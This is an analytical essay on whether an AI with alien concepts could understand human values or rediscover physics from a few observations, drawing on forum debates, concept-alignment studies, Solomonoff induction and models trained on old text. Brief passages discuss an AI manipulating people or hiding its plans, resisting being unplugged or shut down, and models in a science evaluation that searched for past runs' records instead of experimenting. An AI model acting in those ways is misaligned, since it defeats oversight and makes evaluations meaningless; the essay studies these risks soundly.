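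Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, offered a better reason to expect the link. He agreed that human values depend on human internals, but argued that predictions about anything closely tied to human behaviour do too. People are enough like goal-seeking agents that treating them as such is an efficient way to predict them. An efficient model of an election, for example, should therefore contain human values as fairly explicit variables. He was less confident that it would also contain the values people would hold after more reflection. He thought it might, because he finds it useful to have some idea of what a cousin who is growing up will care about later.

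One commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would need to represent both, because people use their professed values to model themselves, which affects what they do. Even when someone tries and fails to explain an ideal, a listener who knows what the speaker means can predict the words more easily. Similarly, knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

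Bushnaq's argument leads to Jilk's conclusion for any AI that has to predict people, including one that wants to stop them from unplugging it. But an AI that only reads physics papers and runs experiments would have little reason to model human values, because the need to model them comes from dealing with people.

An agent could also predict what people do without knowing what they value. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gave the example of someone who drives every day and so accepts a small risk of death. She may value survival very highly but judge the risk poorly, or value it somewhat less and judge the risk well. Both accounts predict that she will drive, so a predictor can use either. An assistant acting on her behalf has to choose, because the first account suggests talking her out of driving and the second suggests leaving her alone. In the extreme case, any behaviour fits a person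 who wants the opposite of what she gets and is perfectly incompetent at getting what she wants. Another commenter replied that facts about evolution and the brain would narrow the possibilities. Steiner answered that they help only if one already knows what evolved creatures tend to want.

One participant in the discussion expects powerful AI to use a very different ontology and still understand humans "just fine". He argues that the human ontology produces a certain amount of predictive error, and that an AI would need different concepts to make much less error. It could still model human concepts, including their mistakes, much as a botanist knows what other people mean by berries. He expects powerful AIs to end up with concepts similar to one another's but different from ours.

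Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later. He thought an AI might well have the human concept of "easy to understand" in its model of people, but he did not expect it to think with that concept as people do. He also questioned whether corrigibility is one of the concepts that depend on the thinker.

### Evidence from language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly test whether AI models agree with people more about physical concepts than about moral or emotional ones. The nearest evidence comes from giving language models psychological tests designed for people, and the results vary by test.

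Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models to list whatever properties or situations came to mind for a word. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. A language model sorted the answers into a few broad categories, and the researchers checked its sorting against human sorting. They then measured how closely each model's use of the categories correlated with people's for the same words. Depending on the model, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.53 for concrete words and between 0.16 and 0.36 for abstract words, half of which named emotions. Every model did better on the concrete words. Two groups of people would correlate above 0.9 on either set.

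In another experiment with 293 abstract nouns, the models produced more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, which fits the prediction that AIs will converge on concepts that are not ours. But abstract nouns are a poor stand-in for concepts that depend on the thinker, since they include words like "theory". The test also measures what comes to mind first, not what a model can work out.

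Results were very different when the researchers asked directly. People had rated 751 nouns by how strongly they related each one to colour, emotion, morality, time and ten other dimensions. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with theirs. The figures for one of the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, were:

| Dimensions | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Senses, such as colour and touch | 0.87 |
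| Social content | 0.81 |
| Emotion, morality and thought | 0.78 |
| Space, quantity and time | 0.64 |
| Self-motion | 0.39 |

All 21 models agreed with people less about space, quantity and time than about emotion and morality. If space, quantity and time are the closest of these to physics, this is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's view would suggest. The ranking is rough because people also agree with one another more on some dimensions than on others. The models' low score for self-motion is weak evidence for his expectation about concepts of action, since they may have scored low simply because they lack bodies.

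Other studies are similarly mixed. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that models matched human ratings well except on sensory and motor dimensions, while Wang and colleagues also found gaps on emotional and social dimensions. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, value Xu's comparison for separating what people learn through language from what they learn by sensing and moving. Some of the missing knowledge seems easy to add. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that a recent study substantially improved models' sensorimotor ratings by training the models further on a sample of human ratings.

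Researchers have also compared whole maps of human and model concepts, built by asking which of two items is more like a third. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) did this with 77 models and 128 everyday objects. The best model's map accounted for about half the variation in the human one. Training a model to follow instructions was among the best predictors of agreement, both for the objects and for a second set of 213 emotion words. So whatever makes a model's map of objects more human also seems to make its map of emotions more human.

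Such maps can agree for fairly shallow reasons. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) compared people with several older language models on 40 German nouns and found that much of the agreement came from a shared distinction between concrete and abstract words.

All these models learned from human writing, which gave them much of h, so we can infer little from the results about an AI trained mainly on readings from scientific instruments.

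### Understanding values and caring about them

An AI might be able to predict which pay deals a workforce will call unfair. It might also have a compact concept of fairness, a short part of its model that makes these predictions and works in new cases. Or it might care about fairness and choose fair deals for that reason. An AI that simulated every worker's brain could make the predictions without the compact concept, and a con artist can have both without caring about fairness.

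At most, Jilk's link means that the AI could predict people and would have a concept of human values. To be safe, it would also have to care about those values or have another motive that keeps it from acting against people. Without such a motive, the ability to predict people could make the AI more dangerous, because it needs that ability to manipulate them or hide its plans from them.

A compact concept of human values would be more useful to the AI's makers. Bushnaq suggested that researchers with good enough tools could find the AI's representation of human values and extract it. If they had also learned how to point an AI at a chosen goal, they could use that representation as the goal. He saw little reason for the AI's own goals to match it by default. Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably point an AI in any intended direction, even if what its makers want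 has a reasonably short translation in the AI's ontology. He guessed that he disagreed with Wentworth more about this than about alien concepts, though Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect such training to work either.

The participant who expects AI to be alien but perceptive compared the problem to his relationship with his neighbour. He knows that $10,000 would make his neighbour very happy, but the neighbour has no way to make him want to hand it over.

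In the same discussion, Gooen proposed having the AI do whatever people would say they accept. One commenter replied that this works as long as the AI has to predict an actual person's reaction. When nobody is present to judge, the AI has to rely on an internal stand-in for human approval, which may have matched actual approval only in the situations that came up in training. Dukakis considered this the ordinary problem of getting a system to generalise. But alien concepts would make the problem harder to detect, since people would struggle to check what the stand-in referred to.

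The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful that an AI that understands human values will come to care about them. He grants that an AI can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks such concepts are more likely to shape current systems' motives because the systems learn them early, from human text. Evolution, by contrast, could not give people the direct goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept.

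Carlsmith also thinks that safety does not require an AI to share humanity's long-term goals. An AI could have quite strange reasons for following instructions and refusing to seize power or resist shutdown, and still be safe, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but are reliable enough to use. He accepts that strange motives would make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems smarter than people.

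## How much can be inferred from a few observations?

Jilk's second premise is that an agent cut off from human books would have to learn about the world by observing it. Information theory sets a minimum number of observations the agent would need. This minimum is small, but it assumes ideal observations, and most real ones provide far less information.

### Counting in bits

Imagine that an agent has a list of hypotheses, exactly one of them true, and makes a yes/no observation. Hypotheses with a combined probability of p predict "yes", and the rest predict "no". With probability p the answer is "yes", which removes 1 − p of the probability. With probability 1 − p it is "no", which removes p. The agent can therefore expect to remove

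p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

of the total. This is never more than half, and it reaches half only when p is one half. A surprising answer can remove more, but the agent can't count on getting one.

An observation that splits the probability evenly between two sets of hypotheses supplies one bit of information. Picking out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes at least log₂ N bits, or about 40 bits for a trillion hypotheses. Each further bit doubles the number of hypotheses the agent can distinguish, so even an enormous list requires few observations if each supplies a full bit.

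Real observations are rarely that good. If the agent can already predict an answer with 99.9 percent confidence, seeing it is worth about 0.01 bit on average. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth about the same if it comes from an instrument that is right only 56 percent of the time. Choosing among a trillion hypotheses takes about 4,000 observations worth 0.01 bit each, provided that none repeats what the others have shown. An agent that made one observation a second would finish in just over an hour, but one that had to wait a month for each would need 333 years.

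Tests that sound strict can also leave many candidates. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky imagines 100 million hypotheses and a test that each wrong one has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. About a hundred wrong hypotheses would still pass. Giving the right one a probability above 50 percent takes about 27 bits of evidence, and this test provides only 20.

### An ideal learner that nobody can build

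This arithmetic takes the list of hypotheses and their probabilities as given. If an agent had no preference among all possible hypotheses, its observations would tell it nothing about anything it had not yet seen. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. An observer learns that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them is

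x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

with the result counted around a clock of 19 hours. It gives 9 for 0.

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives a learner a preference for simple hypotheses. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program l bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner drops programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts using the combined weight of the rest. If a program of 100 bits and one of 120 bits both fit the data, the learner favours the shorter by about a million to one. If a later observation contradicts only the shorter program, the learner drops it and keeps the longer one.

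Such a learner predicts very well in a world with a short description. According to a standard result in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), its total expected squared error over any length of time is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that describes its environment. This limits errors in prediction, but if two theories agree about everything the learner ever sees, it can predict perfectly without finding out which is true.

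No real agent can run Solomonoff induction. The only general way to learn what a program outputs is to run it. Some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can identify all of them. A computer can approach the ideal predictions in the limit by running more programs for longer, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, but it can't tell how close it has come.

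For every predictor that a computer can run, there is also a sequence of zeros and ones on which it never does better than random guessing. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proof. A simple program can produce such a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, writing the opposite of the digit to which the predictor assigns a higher probability.

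Neth raises a second problem, which matters more for an agent that has seen very little data. The length of a program depends on the programming language. In an ordinary language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Someone could design a language in which the reverse is true, and a learner using it would expect a one after seeing ten zeros. Learners with different languages almost surely come to agree as they see more data, but they may disagree badly at the start.

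Like a programming language, an ontology makes some ideas short to express and others long, so an agent with alien concepts might try very different hypotheses first. For an ideal learner, the handicap is at most the length of an interpreter between the two languages, which is the constant c in the earlier comparison of human and AI descriptions. That interpreter might be huge for a whole human mind but quite short for the mathematics of physics.

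Ebtekar and colleagues suggest measuring simplicity relative to everything the learner can already look up. They prove that another predictor can beat an ideal learner of this kind by a significant margin only if the predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. A physics textbook contains a lot of such information, so an agent that could not read one would start at a disadvantage, however well it reasoned.

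### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how far real thinkers fall short of this ideal. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, about one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as a string of bits. After five hours they notice that the string is roughly repeating, and they work out that it describes a grid with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. The changes stop after about seven weeks, when the grid has 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits.

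After years of analysis, researchers are left with two kinds of theory. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to a fixed rule. To check that they haven't just fitted a theory to noise, they show talented students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the remaining 224. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to refute the automaton theories. The third grid, ten years after that, shows how the objects' motions are changing and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as people expected.

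Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used what he saw extremely inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, or possibly from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. He says the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration" at that point, though Newton's mechanics might still be the leading hypothesis.

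Three frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits, five times as many as one of the story's grids. By comparison, one participant in a later discussion recalled Yudkowsky putting the complexity of the laws of physics at only about 500 bits. But the story suggests that the number of raw bits is a poor measure of how much can be inferred. In it, four million bits fit two completely different theories, and 128 bits from a new picture were enough to decide between them.

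Better reasoning also has a limited effect on how much data an agent needs. A reader of the story compared an agent that eliminates half the remaining hypotheses with each observation to one that eliminates a quarter. With a trillion hypotheses, the first needs about 40 observations and the second about 96. The ratio of 2.4 stays the same however many hypotheses there are. Larger savings have to come from noticing information that a weaker reasoner would miss altogether.

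Another reader objected that the people in the story bring a lifetime of experience to the grids, which a mind that had seen only the grids would lack. Yudkowsky answers in the story that mathematicians could have invented calculus and higher-dimensional spaces without ever seeing a moving ball. That seems right about mathematics, which an isolated agent could also develop. But even Yudkowsky's geniuses need more than the grids to conquer the aliens. They first gain access to the aliens' network, read some of their physics papers and send orders to their laboratories.

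### What a webcam cannot see

In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He read Yudkowsky as saying that the AI would give Newtonian gravity a high probability and general relativity a decent one. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but titotal argued that writing down the equations while playing with mathematics would not count as a deduction. He wanted to know whether the AI could learn something useful from the frames.

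He grants that an AI could learn a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near the middle of the red patch move further than markings near its edge. Some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this, the AI could infer that it is seeing a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would show that the apple's speed is changing. After that, each frame mostly repeats the ones before it, so once the AI is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, it learns very little from a 21st frame.

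The quantities that matter for gravity are also far too small to show up. Newton's law says that two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure is less than a tenth of this, apparently because he left out the division. If nothing else acted on the apples, they would meet in a little over a day, rather than the five days he gives.

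His conclusion still holds after the correction. In ten seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres toward the other, roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the two apples. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not reveal this attraction, because two apples side by side alter the flow of air and could drift together for that reason. In the webcam video, the apples would appear to fall in parallel. If anything, an observer who knew nothing about the Earth would count that as evidence against a force between masses.

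Many other explanations fit the fall at least as well. The camera might be on a spaceship that is accelerating upwards, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might naturally speed up. To reach Newton's explanation, the AI has to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of view. It would also have to work out how the force changes with distance, but an apple that falls one metre ends up only about 50 nanometres lower than it would if gravity were the same at every height. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because its corrections to Newton's law near the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion.

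The blade of grass doesn't help much, because its shape depends on its weight, its stiffness and the pressure inside its cells, none of which the AI knows. titotal also revealed that the apple and grass in his article were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

For contrast, he describes how people did detect the attraction between ordinary objects. In 1798 Henry Cavendish took a rod with a small lead ball at each end, hung it from a wire, and placed a much heavier ball of about 160 kilograms near each small one. The attraction twisted the wire slightly. This force was roughly 50,000 times the one between the two apples, but measuring it still took a deliberate experiment, with the apparatus shut away from draughts.

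### Is general relativity simpler than it looks?

In the comments, one of titotal's critics argued that he had wrongly treated Newton's theory as the default. Both theories predict almost the same force between slow, light objects, so seeing that force does not favour either. General relativity can be written as a single line,

R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

which relates the curvature of space and time, on the left, to matter and energy, on the right. It looks complicated to people because they find flat space obvious and have to learn about curved space. An agent equally familiar with both might not consider it much more complicated than Newton's law. The critic added that titotal was confusing a theory's simplicity with how easily a computer can simulate it.

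titotal partly agreed. Given everything Einstein knew about light and electricity, he said, general relativity may well have been the simplest theory that fitted. An AI with three pictures has none of that evidence and no reason to look for a theory that would unify it. Another commenter pointed out that an inverse-square force is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. titotal accepted this too, but replied that nothing in the frames shows the force changing with distance in the first place.

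Others said he had given the AI too little to work with. A real photograph has a background, shadows and reflections, and the laws of physics might fit in less than a kilobyte. But a learner also needs what another commenter called *bridge rules*, which connect the laws to the pixels. It has to infer a camera, a planet and apples to explain the video using Newtonian gravity, and describing them takes far more bits than the law does. Solomonoff induction penalises total length, so a messier law with shorter bridge rules might rank higher. The first commenter thought a gigabyte of video would probably be enough even if the bridge rules took about a megabyte.

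Nobody in the exchange calculated how much of a video is relevant to choosing between theories of gravity. The critic who defended general relativity's simplicity declined to defend the three-frame claim. The claim seems plausible only if it is about what a superintelligence could think of.

### Thinking of a theory and knowing that it is true

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that most of the evidence needed to establish a theory is needed just to think of it. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if observations contradicted general relativity, he said he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this confidence on the grounds that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to single out the right equations from a vast number of alternatives. He thinks Einstein is unlikely to have had exactly enough evidence to consider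 the theory without also having enough to believe it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that most theorists who are sure of their theories are wrong, so Einstein might just have been lucky. If a million theorists guess at random, one of them may well hit on a theory that takes 20 bits of evidence to single out. That theorist has the right equations but no more reason to believe them than the others have for theirs. A computer could print every equation up to a certain length without using any observations. The list would include general relativity, but the computer could not use it to build anything without evidence that singled it out from the rest.

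An agent could be good at inventing hypotheses and still lack the evidence to choose between them. Experiments with models trained only on old texts mainly test the ability to invent hypotheses, since the evidence for later discoveries is often already in the texts.

Inventing hypotheses also takes a lot of computation when the agent has little to build on. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ programs 500 bits long, so no physical computer could try them all to find the laws of physics. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist distinguishes between what data imply and what anyone can work out from them in practice. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a few hundred cities, but trying every route would take longer than the universe will last. Learners avoid such searches by reusing concepts they already have. He thinks a superintelligence with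 no knowledge of the world is impossible, because stored concepts are most of what would make it intelligent.

If he is right, Jilk's agent could not be both superintelligent and ignorant of everything. It would have built its alien concepts from some kind of experience, so it would not start rebuilding science from nothing. Its head start would depend on that experience. For example, a mind that had only studied computer networks would know a lot of mathematics but very little chemistry.

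### Why watching is often not enough

Suppose an agent watches a street through a camera and finds that open umbrellas and wet pavements nearly always go together. Let A stand for open umbrellas and B for wet pavements. The rules of probability allow it to write how often they occur together in two ways:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Suppose an agent observes only how often open umbrellas and wet pavements occur together. Umbrellas might make pavements wet, wet pavements might make people open umbrellas, or rain might cause both. All three accounts can reproduce the frequencies exactly, however long the agent watches. But if the agent can have someone open an umbrella on a dry day, it will see that the pavement stays dry and can rule out the first account.

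Cavendish used the same method. He moved the heavy balls from one side of the small ones to the other, and the rod swung the other way. The wire, the room and the air were much the same as before, so the change had to come from the heavy balls.

Intervening also lets an agent learn more from each observation. An agent that only watches may be able to predict nearly everything it sees, and so gain 0.01 bit or less each time. If it can set up a situation in which its leading theories disagree, a single result may provide close to a full bit. In the example of a trillion hypotheses, this would reduce the number of observations needed from 4,000 to 40. However, setting up a good experiment may take much longer than watching another frame.

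Observation is sometimes enough without experiments, because conditions vary naturally. Newton could not move the Moon, but he knew it was about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the apple's rate, and its orbit shows that it does. The timing of events or a third factor can also reveal what causes what. An agent with a telescope could therefore infer much more than one with a webcam pointed at an apple.

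More video of the apple would not rule out titotal's accelerating spaceship, because uniform gravity and steady acceleration have the same effects inside a small enough room. Einstein built general relativity on this equivalence. The difference appears only when comparing objects some distance apart. Two apples dropped half a metre apart on Earth both fall towards the planet's centre, so their paths converge by about 80 nanometres over a one-metre fall, whereas in a spaceship they would stay parallel. The agent would have to know that this difference was worth looking for, and then build something that could measure it.

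### How Einstein could be confident

General relativity is the best historical case for learning a lot from existing data. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the sun slowly shifts. The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift, but in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb revised the figure to 43 in 1882, though titotal gives the older number.

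In November 1915 Einstein calculated what his new theory implied. For each orbit, the closest point should advance by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (half its longest diameter) and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no adjustable number with which to force the match. An earlier version of his theory had given only 18 arcseconds, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it.

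Mercury's orbit alone could not have singled out general relativity, however. If a wrong theory could equally well have predicted anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds, it had about a one in ten chance of coming within five arcseconds of the observed value, so the match provides a little over 3 bits of evidence. Einstein narrowed the possibilities mainly through other constraints. His theory had to reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak, agree with special relativity where there is no gravity, and make all objects fall alike. Each requirement summarized a long history of measurements.

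British astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun to check the theory's prediction that light grazing the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the eight-year wait for this test held up no real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already shown the theory to be correct. In their view, people insist on new data partly because they are prone to hindsight bias and tempted to fit their theories to known results, which a better reasoner would not need to guard against. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Einstein’s Speed*, which describes a scientist who finds a strong regularity in old data before anyone has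 tested it on a new prediction.

The eight years match the gap between 1911, when Einstein first proposed looking for the deflection of starlight during an eclipse, and 1919, when it was measured. He did not yet have general relativity in 1911, and he predicted a deflection of only 0.83 arcseconds, about half the right value. He finished the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the measurement.

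The correct dates both support and weaken the case for reasoning from old data. Einstein corrected his prediction without any new measurement of starlight, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But his earlier prediction also came from careful reasoning, and it was wrong by a factor of two. Expeditions tried to measure the deflection in 1912 and 1914, but rain stopped the first and the outbreak of war stopped the second. If they had succeeded, their measurements would have refuted the figure he had published.

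Einstein could also look up Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier's result rested on observations of Mercury crossing the sun between 1697 and 1848, which astronomers had timed with telescopes and good clocks. An agent that could not read these records would have to measure the orbit itself. That might not take 150 years, because astronomers in the 1960s and 1970s confirmed the shift in the orbit with only a few years of radar measurements, but the agent would have to build the radar first.

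## What happened when machines were asked to rediscover science

Researchers have withheld parts of human knowledge from machines and tested how much the machines could recover. Some of these systems lacked only recent science, while others had no human language and worked from lists of positions and times. Nobody has built an agent with alien concepts and watched it reconstruct physics.

### Language models trained on old text

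In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test at an AI summit in New Delhi. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. Hassabis thinks this could show whether an AI has general intelligence, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a *Nature* article about such attempts. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld had suggested a similar test a year earlier in *The Einstein Test* (2025), where the target could be any known breakthrough.

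A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with far more than Jilk's agent. It would have human language, calculus, special relativity and the measurements of Mercury's orbit. It could also have part of general relativity, since Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The model would mainly have to find the right mathematics, much of which was already in print.

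Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier date. He trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model, called Machina Mirabilis or GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift. The model reportedly once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of its old books without working out how the phenomena were connected.

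Even the good answer is hard to interpret. Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard version's training text included some material from after 1900. He built a stricter version without it. The lift is also a big hint, because Einstein used it to argue that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

Talkie is a larger model with a later cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, but they report no such test.

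Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after being shown a few examples. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model Talkie was given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the function that moves it back. This only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign, though the researchers think it suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The result is modest, but it bears on Jilk's first premise, because the model picked up a little of a notation that was absent from its training text.

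Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduce TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913. They intend it mainly for research on language and history. They also compared several old-text models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25 percent:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
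|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so its failure to invent relativity is almost no evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Unfamiliar wording may explain part of its poor performance. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in older prose, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained about four percentage points, while Qwen3-4B lost twelve.

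It will be difficult to build a much stronger model this way. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Text quality is also a problem because the text comes from scanned pages. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30 percent as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. A 1911 model with the reasoning ability of today's best systems would therefore need a better way of learning from limited text, as well as more old books.

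### How later knowledge leaks in

A test of rediscovery fails if the answer is already in the training data. This problem, called leakage, is hard to avoid because old books may have modern introductions and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to publications that a catalogue had dated by the first volume in a series. As a result, a model with a 1913 cutoff had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had some details about the United Nations.

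Modern software can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues found that AI systems for reading scanned pages tended to insert modern facts. Turning a text predictor into a chatbot usually requires example conversations, and a modern AI that writes or grades them also passes on modern habits. After this training, an early version of Talkie answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1913.

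One way to detect leakage is to measure how poorly a model predicts descriptions of events after its cutoff date. This measure, called surprise, is the −log₂ p penalty from the model's training, summed over the description and divided by the description's length in bytes. A model trained on no text written after 1913 should have higher surprise on an account of the Moon landing than on an account of Waterloo. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff dates of the models trained on old text, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat.

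Averages can hide individual leaks, so the researchers also asked the models about 1,744 of the events and had a modern model mark the answers. Under the more lenient marking, which did not require the correct year, the conversational version of Talkie gave correct information about 0.9 percent of the events after its cutoff, or roughly nine of them. But it did so for only 53 percent of earlier events, which its training text could have covered, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the text contained no leak. A low average also gives little assurance in the 1911 test, because a single misdated physics article might reveal the theory.

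Using a recent training cutoff avoids the shortage of text. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained modern models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects on gene activity. They counted the proposals that exactly matched results from after the models' cutoffs. Models made more of these discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once.

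The accompanying theory implies that such models must also make mistakes. If half of the plausible new statements are true, a model would produce, on average, one false statement for every discovery. It would still need evidence to tell which of its hypotheses are true.

### Discoveries in disguise and invented worlds

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, gives modern models puzzles based on landmark discoveries, with the specialist terms removed so that the models have to reconstruct the solutions rather than recall them.

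Even a good disguise leaves the solution somewhere in the training data. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) avoids this by using invented science. The researchers, who work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, created five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules, which make experiments turn out quite differently than they would on Earth. The researchers keep the rules secret so that future models are not trained on them.

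The system tested, Albert, is a language model that takes several roles in turn. It begins by making some observations. As theorist, it then proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them. As director, it chooses one, and as technician, it carries out the experiment with three to six fictitious instruments. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. If every world had five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of 25. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, and both models now have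 successors.

These results are the best evidence so far that a machine can work out unfamiliar rules through its own experiments. The scoring was generous in that Albert lost no points for submitting false rules alongside true ones. If an agent had to build a machine from its theory, false rules could make the machine fail. However, partly correct rules earned no points.

In early runs, some of the models searched for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, until the researchers separated the runs. Jilk's agent would have the same incentive to use human records if it could make any sense of them.

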